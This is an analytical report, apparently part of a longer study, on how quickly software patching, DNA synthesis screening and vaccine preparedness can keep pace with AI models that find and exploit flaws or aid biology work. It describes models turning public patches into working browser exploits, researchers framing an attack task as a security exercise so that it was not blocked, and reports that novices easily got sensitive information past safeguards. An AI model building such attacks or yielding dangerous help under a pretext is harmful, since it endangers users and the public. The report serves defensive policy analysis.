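Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was much faster. In early 2026 Anthropic sent it a confirmed flaw found with an earlier Claude model, and Mozilla asked for more. It then received over 100 bug reports, which it treated as an emergency and assigned to several engineering teams. Most of the fixes reached users in February, within a few weeks of the first report, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

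With Mythos Preview, Mozilla then found and fixed 271 flaws for a single version, Firefox 150, nearly three times the 97 that maintainers had fixed across all 281 projects in Anthropic's count by 22 May. Like those projects, Firefox is open source, but Mozilla has paid engineers who know the program and can drop other work in an emergency. Some of the flaws would have been hard to find in any other way. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that several could help an attacker escape from the browser's sandbox, which keeps a hacked web page away from the rest of the computer. Fuzzing, the usual method of feeding a program random input, rarely finds such flaws.

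Customers of Claude Security, a product that looks for software flaws and proposes repairs, also moved quickly. They fixed over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, or about 100 a day. Anthropic says these companies were faster than open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to coordinate with volunteers. It didn't report how serious the flaws were, so they may also have been easier to fix.

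The number of published fixes has grown accordingly. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, had 167 security patches, according to *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). But official counts can mislead, because Mozilla used to group some flaws found by its own staff under one identifier and now publishes a separate notice for each, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). The research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks flaws published by 21 large software organisations, thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains part of the recent rise, but probably not all of it.

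### Turning fixes into attacks

Publishing a fix can help attackers before it helps users. In an open-source program, the corrected code is often public days or weeks before the next version comes out. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users' machines is called the patch gap. During that time, an attacker who understands the fix can use the flaw against anyone who doesn't have the fix yet.

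Turning a patch into a working attack used to require rare skills. In June 2026 Anthropic published a test in which Mythos Preview studied 18 recent Firefox patches and built working attacks from 8 of them. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. The slowest of the Windows attacks took about 5.7 hours, according to the Axios article *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

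Updates usually contain many fixes, so the model's chance of getting a working attack from a whole update is higher than its 8 in 18 success rate on single fixes. If each fix had an independent 44% chance of giving the model a working attack, an update with five fixes would have a 95% chance of giving it at least one. Real fixes vary in how useful they are to an attacker, and many of these attacks would still have to get past Firefox's sandbox.

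By October, a model that anyone could download could use public information about security fixes to build working attacks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave the model, GLM-5.3, public information about fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer, which could include saved passwords. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days, and the fastest took about 12 hours. The researchers presented the task as a security exercise, and none of the companies that gave them access to the model blocked it.

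The $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on its Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline environment, so an attacker starting from scratch would pay more than $1,000 for the first success. Later attacks would be cheap, though, and a single one could be used against many of the browser's 200 million users.

Against the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 also had to combine a published fix with a flaw that nobody had reported. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model found this flaw again on every attempt. Epoch AI told Mozilla about the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159. That should make similar attacks harder, although Epoch AI hasn't established that they would fail.

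The same approach failed against Google Chrome, even after about $100,000 of computing. This is some evidence that a well-defended browser can still resist today's downloadable models, but Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

### Mozilla's response

Mozilla had already seen signs that GLM-5.3 could exploit some of the flaws that Mozilla had fixed with help from stronger models. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla has halved its release cycle and moved to weekly updates. Mozilla also keeps certain tests private until a fix ships, because they can reveal how the flaw works.

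Weekly updates reduce users' exposure to attacks but don't eliminate it. Suppose that Mozilla publishes a fix at a random point between two updates and an attacker needs two days to turn it into an attack. With updates every 14 days, the attack is ready before the next update 86% of the time, and users are exposed for 5.1 days on average. With updates every 7 days, these figures fall to 71% and 1.8 days. When the attack is ready first, the attacker has an average of 2.5 days to use it instead of 6. Shortening the interval further will be harder because a browser needs several days of testing before release.

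Mozilla's next idea is to release fixes for different layers of protection at different times. An attacker usually needs at least two flaws to take over the browser, one to run code in the part that displays web pages and another to escape the sandbox. If the public never sees unshipped fixes for both layers at once, each fix reveals only half of what an attacker needs. Mozilla hasn't announced a date for this change.

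The plan should make attacks harder, but Epoch AI's results show that it has limits, since GLM-5.3 found a missing piece on its own. Staggering works best if Mozilla has already found and fixed most of the flaws that an attacker's model could find. Mozilla believes early access to the best models helped it do this for many deep flaws. Delaying an urgent fix just to keep to the schedule would be a mistake, and Mozilla says it doesn't want the new system to slow repairs.

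Many other projects have fewer options. KIberblick also reports that in August somebody scanned a proposed security fix for the programming language OCaml ten minutes after it appeared. Keeping source code private gives only limited protection, because AI is getting better at reading finished programs, as the Windows test showed. Epoch AI is particularly worried about internet routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

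### Waiting for users to install the fix

Organisations often take weeks to install a fix once it is available. TechInformed cites research in which mid-sized businesses took an average of 56 days to remove a known weakness. The delay is partly because security teams often test a fix first to avoid crashes, and many fixes require them to take a system offline.

Attackers can move much faster. Digital Today reports that they were using a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after the flaw became public. They were using one in another program, Marimo, after 9 hours and 41 minutes. Most flaws probably never attract an attack this quickly, but an organisation can't know in advance which ones will.

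If installation follows the exponential curve used earlier for partly finished responses, with an average of 56 days, 98% of machines are still exposed one day after a fix comes out, 88% after a week and 59% after 30 days. Cutting the average to 7 days lowers those shares to 87%, 37% and 1%. Faster installation therefore helps most against attacks that spread over weeks. Against an attack within hours, organisations need measures that work without the fix, such as stricter default settings, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and detailed logs.

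The same curve helps show how much could have been finished before GLM-5.3 came out. If maintainers fixed a flaw two weeks after Anthropic reported it on 7 April, and shipped the new version four days later, 128 days were left for installation. With an average installation time of 56 days, about 10% of machines would still have been exposed when the weights came out. If the maintainers took the full 90 days to fix the flaw, only 52 days were left for installation, and about 40% of machines would have been exposed. For the thousands of reported flaws that still had no fix in November, the share was close to 100%.

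### The cost of haste

Installing fixes faster can also cause failures. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Organisations were rushing at the time to fix flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on that work. Hurried patching is only a possible cause of the other outages, and Microsoft denied that AI had caused its own.

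Whether to test a fix before installing it depends on how likely an attack is during the test. Let q be the probability that the fix would cause an outage that testing would prevent, and O the cost of that outage. Let h be the daily probability of an attack through the unfixed flaw, A the cost of the attack and t the number of days that the test takes. Testing is worthwhile if

qO > htA.

Suppose an organisation has an untested fix with a 2% chance of causing a $1 million outage, so testing it first saves $20,000 on average. The test takes three days, and a successful attack in that time would cost $5 million. If the chance of a successful attack is 0.01% a day, waiting costs $1,500 on average, and the organisation should test. If a cheap AI model raises that chance to 1% a day, waiting costs $150,000 on average, and the organisation should install the fix at once. Testing first is the better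 choice as long as the chance is below about 0.13% a day.

The calculation is harder for a hospital or an air traffic system, where an outage can endanger people. A large O justifies more testing, but these places are also attractive targets, so h and A may be large too. Their operators can reduce the conflict between testing and speed by installing a fix on a few less critical machines first and keeping a quick way to undo it. That takes spare equipment and staff, which smaller hospitals in particular may not have.

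## How long biological defences take

Biological defences depend on laboratories, factories and government rules, so they usually take longer to put in place than software fixes. In May 2025, Anthropic acted because it suspected that one of its models could help people make biological weapons. A year and a half later, the main American rule for checking orders of synthetic DNA was still ten months from taking full effect.

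### The first evidence

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, although it had not yet determined whether the model needed them (*Activating ASL3 protections*). The company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would meaningfully help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons (*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, 2025).

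Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to the plans written with Claude Opus 4, and those plans had far fewer critical failures. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Claude had gone from below expert level to well above it within a year. There was much less evidence from real laboratories. In 2024 Anthropic had run a pilot in which eight people did basic tasks, and Claude made no measurable difference.

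In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, its threshold for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. Its previous models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push the agent over it. The agent correctly answered 4 of 10 hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, but it scored below the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory protocols. Seven outside experts thought that it would be most useful to people who already had laboratory experience, and that its mistakes could still delay a semi-experienced user by months.

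May 2025 is one reasonable date for the first evidence. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, trace the concern to a classroom exercise with earlier chatbots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Controlled studies by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND then found that chatbots gave no significant benefit over the internet, so an informed person could still have doubted the danger in 2024.

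Both companies had safeguards ready when they released these models, which is about as quick as a response can be. Anthropic had started preparing before it had a model that seemed to need them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Its classifiers block a narrow range of dangerous content, and more than 100 security controls make the weights harder to steal. However, Anthropic later found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which shows that a safeguard can be switched on without being fully effective.

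### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, which began in June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

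| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

AI therefore didn't help people finish the core sequence, but too few people finished it to show whether AI can help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled the tasks in an analysis designed after the trial, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These models probably gave novices modest help, and a very large effect seems unlikely.

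Results on computer-based tasks were very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with scientific and programming experience each worked in only one condition. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. That comparison may overstate how well the novices did, since they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

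AI models working alone often outperformed the novices who were using them. The novices were evidently getting less out of the models than they could have, so AI may help novices more as they get better at using it, even if the models don't improve. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, but only 11% used Opus 4, so this is a weak test of Anthropic's stricter protections.

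### Why verification is slow

Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, 237 days after the first session and about nine months after Anthropic had acted. The laboratory work took 57 of those days, and analysis and publication took the other 180. OpenAI released GPT-5 when participants had about two weeks left, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by the time the results were published. The trial provided good evidence about the models of mid-2025, but developers and governments needed evidence about newer ones.

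Tests of knowledge are much faster. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, had early versions of GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026, which was long enough to find that the model exceeded every expert score on SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the next model beat all previously tested ones on three of four such tests. But a week is too short to test whether a novice can turn that knowledge into laboratory work.

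A more conclusive trial would need to be larger. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed without AI and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. By the usual approximation for a one-sided test at the 5% level, they need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A larger laboratory could take them all at once, but the cells would take just as long to grow. Researchers could save more time by publishing interim results and measuring intermediate steps, since those steps provide useful evidence even when few people finish.

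If a company waited for a trial before adding safeguards, it would have to keep each new model off the market for most of a year. So the decisions to add safeguards in May and July 2025 look sensible, even though neither company could prove that its model was dangerous.

### Downloadable models in biology

Precautionary safeguards work only on the models that have them. Z.ai's downloadable GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful uses.

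"A few months" is a rough figure from a single evaluation, and the lag in biology is much less well measured than the lag in hacking. But if GLM-5.2 was that close to the leading models of spring 2026, it probably at least matched Opus 4, which was a year older than those models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, so people could download comparable help with no effective safeguards at most 13 months after the first evidence. A verification trial like that of Hong and colleagues would take up about eight months of that warning window.

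Specialised biological models work with genetic sequences or proteins instead of ordinary language, so training them to refuse harmful requests makes little sense. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5% of the tools rated as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Some developers leave dangerous viruses out of the training data, but other researchers have partly restored the missing ability with further training.

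### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories commonly order synthetic DNA from companies. A supplier can check whether the requested sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen or toxin and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This screening can stop a buyer no matter which AI model gave the advice, including one running on a private machine.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the first steps towards nucleic acid screening to 2002, when scientists showed that they could make poliovirus chemically. Companies had voluntary screening software by the mid-2000s. The US government's attempt to make buyers use suppliers that screen has gone slowly.

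| Date | Step in the United States |
|---|---|
| 29 April 2024 | The White House issues a framework for recipients of federal research money |
| 26 April 2025 | Parts of the framework are due to take effect |
| 5 May 2025 | An executive order tells agencies to revise or replace it |
| About August 2025 | The deadline for a replacement passes |
| 5 November 2026 | The White House issues the new policy |
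| October 2027 | The new policy takes full effect |

The order to replace the 2024 US framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening came nine days after parts of the framework were due to start. The replacement was then 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation. The early dates come from *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, and from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

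October 2027 is about 29 months after the release of Opus 4. With a warning window of 13 months, the margin is 13 − 29 = −16 months. The government started before Opus 4 existed, and the whole process will have taken more than 41 months, counting from the 2024 framework.

The new policy is much stronger than the old one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test screening systems. These systems must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. Benchtop machines, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory, must not run jobs that an approved system hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

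But the policy binds only people and institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences, so a supplier with purely private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University criticised the rules for not covering the many benchtop machines already in use, and that Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

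*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets a 2030 goal for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers. Sentinel Bio also wants 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those did it well, 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. More than a quarter would miss it, which is why Sentinel Bio wants to keep attackers from learning which ones would. Monrad and colleagues also know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

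Only a law can require DNA synthesis screening across the whole American market, and two bipartisan bills were pending in Congress in November 2026. NTI wants them merged and passed early in the next Congress, with binding rules due a year later, which would be 2028 at the earliest. Industry opposition doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

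Other countries need rules too, because an attacker can order synthetic nucleic acids from abroad. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also describes efforts in Britain and New Zealand. It suggests that American requirements could spread screening faster than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

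Screening software also has to keep up with AI. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four tools that their makers had recently improved against AI-redesigned proteins. Two already worked well on short fragments and upgrades helped the others, but Horvitz sees an urgent need for new methods. Sentinel Bio accepts that screening could become less reliable than it had hoped. The American policy calls for a review at least every four years, which is far too slow unless NIST updates its standards between reviews.

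### Detecting an outbreak and making a vaccine

If prevention fails, the remaining defences begin only after people have been infected. Doctors may notice unusual cases, and laboratories can look for pathogens in patients' samples or in wastewater. Routine tests check for known diseases, so a new or altered virus may take longer to identify. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) examines how existing monitoring systems failed during the COVID-19 pandemic and discusses how to build, finance and govern a system that is always ready. These were still questions in August 2026, which suggests that the United States was a long way from having such a system.

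The international goal for vaccines is the 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine development, backed in 2021. It aims to have a safe and effective vaccine ready for initial use and large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat, less than a third of the time the first COVID-19 vaccines took. To meet that goal, scientists have to develop prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance, while manufacturers and regulators prepare factories and trial procedures. The 100 days was still a target in December 2026.

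Even 100 days is a long time in an epidemic. If infections double every week, they grow about 20,000-fold in that time, so 10 infections on the day of identification become 200,000. If masks, testing and isolation lengthen the doubling time to two weeks, the same 10 become about 1,400. With weekly doubling, identifying the threat three weeks earlier means that only an eighth as many people are infected when the 100 days begin. A vaccine that is ready on day 100 still has to reach people, which takes further months for a large population.

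Defenders can use AI to find and repair a software flaw before anyone attacks it, but they can't finish a vaccine against a virus they have never seen. A warning from an AI test in May 2025 could give governments a reason to pay for prototypes, factories, protective equipment and monitoring in advance, but it didn't start the 100 days. Gronvall makes a similar case for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks. These preparations therefore have value even if the warning about AI turns out to be wrong.

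### The physical barrier

The calculation so far assumes that the danger begins when the model can be downloaded. Many biologists would object that, besides good advice, an attacker needs materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people normally learn by working beside someone experienced. If acquiring these takes another two years, the window is 37 months instead of 13, and the American screening policy takes full effect eight months before the window closes.

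The trial by Hong and colleagues supports this objection. More than 90% of participants failed to complete the core tasks, although they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to find their own materials or combine the steps into a single project. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual AI model, perhaps because technique is easier to learn by watching. Chan and colleagues conclude from the wider evidence that AI helps mostly with digital work, and that no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that scientists then made and confirmed in a laboratory.

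The barrier isn't absolute, since five people completed the core tasks without any AI. Participants had at most 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help. A determined attacker could keep trying for much longer. Growing cells, which experts had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, was easier than they thought. According to an analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, the whole barrier is overstated, partly because recent models can accurately guide a user through reconstructing a known virus. Finding out how many novices could follow that guidance would take another laboratory trial.

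Automation could also weaken the barrier by doing the manual work for the attacker. In experiments that Chan and colleagues describe, a program written by an OpenAI model directed a robot that assembled DNA correctly, and another AI system with a two-armed robot grew cells about as well as people did. These demonstrations took place in professional laboratories, and somebody still had to supply the machines and materials. But they involved the kind of manual work that many novices failed at.

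The barrier probably still gives substantial extra time against a lone novice. It gives much less against someone with laboratory training, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, or against a group that can pool its skills. The trials also provide little evidence about these people, since Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Commercial laboratories that run experiments for customers could reduce the novice's disadvantage by doing the work that the novice lacks the skill to do. In November 2026, Sentinel Bio was only starting a programme to safeguard such services.

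## How long before others have the same capability

In hacking, the best-measured case, the misuse window has usually closed when someone published the weights of a capable enough model. In 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months on most measures.

### Four ways a capability spreads

A rival can develop the same capability independently and publish the weights. Training can become cheap enough for smaller developers. A developer can train its own model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), or somebody can steal the weights. Others have the capability once any one of these happens. If each of these four events had an independent 10% chance of happening within five months, the chance of at least one would be 34%.

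Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained the role of cost in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls every year. Suppose the first developer to reach that level pays C₀, and the cost then falls by a factor of f each year. A developer with a budget of B can afford to reach the same level after

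t = ln(C₀/B) / ln f years.

If C₀ is $1 billion and f is 3, a developer with $100 million has to wait 2.1 years, and one with $10 million 4.2 years. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Falling costs also let the leader get a better model for the same budget, which they call the performance effect. The leader can therefore stay ahead indefinitely while each of its older capabilities spreads to everyone else.

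The computation needed to reach a given capability seems to fall too slowly to explain lags of a few months by itself. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 142.0. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1, released 93 days later, scored 142.2 with about an eighth of the estimated training computation. If this trend were the whole explanation, the computation needed would have been falling by a factor of about 4,000 per year. More likely, DeepSeek trained more efficiently to begin with, or learned from other companies' published methods or models.

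Distillation can save a developer much of the work of learning what good answers look like. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that a security firm suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from American models. But distilling a model requires access to it, and at first Anthropic let only about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview. Axios reported in August that Z.ai had improved GLM-5.3's hacking by a different method, training it on hacking tasks in controlled environments. Restricting access to Mythos Preview probably made it hard to copy, but couldn't stop rivals from training models on exercises of their own.

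Theft can give others the same capability without delay, since someone who copies the weights on the day training ends has the model before most defenders have heard of it. But a government that steals a model may well keep it secret, in which case ordinary criminals would still have to wait.

### Measuring the lag

To measure an open-weight lag, testers look for the earliest closed model that performs as well as the open one and subtract the release dates:

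L = release date of the open model − release date of the closed model it equals.

AISI compared models on 70 short hacking tasks, from ones a data analyst could do to ones that require ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it.

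AISI gives the second figure less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. The difference matters for the warning window because an experienced criminal can do the planning and use the model for individual steps. The four-month lag is therefore probably the better guide to when experts will benefit, while the seven-month lag is more relevant to novices, who need the model to do everything.

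A single test can give two different lags. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Kimi K3 completed the test, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts. The first model to complete it was Mythos Preview, announced 111 days before the planned release date. But K3 averaged 17 steps, about as many as Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February, so measured by average steps the lag was 172 days.

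Other organisations have used different tests. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research based on 291 hacking tasks. Barry used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI collects its findings on other abilities in *Open-weight models*.

| Published | Measured by | Ability | Open-weight lag |
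|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| 2026 | Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for open models of January to September 2025 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General and hacking, GLM-5.2 only | About 6 months (general), about 4 months (hacking) |
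| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The rows shouldn't be read as a trend, because AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and looked at different open models. The lag in hacking didn't necessarily grow between July and October. AISI's comparison with its own 2025 results is better evidence of change, and it shows that the lag shrank.

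Matching one model with another is also imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, between GPT-5 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). The lag is 8.4 months if K2.6 is matched with GPT-5 and 5.0 months if it is matched with Gemini 3 Pro. The margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, a model released three days later. An average over several models, like the four months in the table, is more reliable than any single pair.

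Developers can train for well-known public tests, which makes a model look closer to the leaders than it is in real use. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

These figures show how old the closed models are that open ones have now matched, but defenders would rather know when an open model will match today's best closed one. The past lag is a good guide to the future one only if progress is steady, and in spring 2026 it wasn't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. AISI therefore warned that its lag of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would make the same jump. If that lag holds, a downloadable model would match GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, between early January and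 early April 2027.

### From a server to a home computer

Publishing a model's weights doesn't immediately let everyone run it on their own computer. *GLM-5.3* lists 753 billion parameters, which take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte each, while a high-end gaming card has around 32 gigabytes of memory. Even a version compressed to half a byte per parameter would need about a dozen such cards, so most people who want to use the model have to rent a server. Many people are evidently interested, since the model's page showed over 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions.

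The hardware barrier may not last long. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. If the same lag applies to hacking, a model as capable as Mythos Preview could run on a gaming computer by about April 2027. Criminals who can afford to rent servers won't need to wait, but they will leave payment records and the provider may notice what they are doing, neither of which would happen if they ran the model at home.

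Open models are often cheaper to run as well. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. With $1,000, an attacker could attempt 80 such tasks using Opus 4.5 or about 3,600 using V4-Pro. A capability that was expensive to use when it first appeared can therefore be cheap enough for mass attacks by the time it is freely available.

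### GLM-5.3 and Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Logan Graham, who leads the company's testing for dangerous capabilities, forecast that other laboratories would have equivalents in 6 to 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days later, and AISI found it about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. OpenAI must have been training it long before the announcement, so the two companies reached the same point at nearly the same time. But GPT-5.5 was a closed model with safeguards, so its release didn't end the misuse window.

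Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Baptista and Chen quote a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, the weights came out on 28 August, 143 days after the Mythos announcement. That would be 40 days sooner than the shortest time in Graham's forecast, but well within AISI's range for the open-weight lag.

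Whether GLM-5.3 was really an equivalent depends on the kind of hacking. The scores below come from *GLM-5.3*.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws), score | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks), score | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym (building attacks), solved in 2 hours, of 869 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, solved in 6 hours, of 869 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

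Z.ai labels the Anthropic column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", while eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes the same scores to Claude Mythos 5. Both models are newer than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, so the comparison may understate how close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 matched the two leading models at finding flaws, but all three scored within a point of each other, so the test may have become too easy to separate them. GLM-5.3 was clearly behind at building attacks, and extra time didn't help it catch up. Going from two hours to six increased the number of tasks it solved by 24%, compared with about 36% for the other two.

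Building attacks is more important than finding flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into components of an attack and combine those into a complete one. By that standard, GLM-5.3 isn't equivalent to Mythos Preview just because it scores nearly as well on CyberGym.

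GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score of 54.4 does not measure how many complete attacks it can build, because the test gives credit for each stage on the way to a full attack. The test uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Kimi K3 scored 32% when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, without ever reaching the last stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached that stage for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

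Other testers found GLM-5.3 strong but still behind the leading models. The security company Irregular reported that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, which supports Z.ai's own scores (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). If Barry counted the six to seven months back from the release of the weights, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of about February, before the Mythos announcement.

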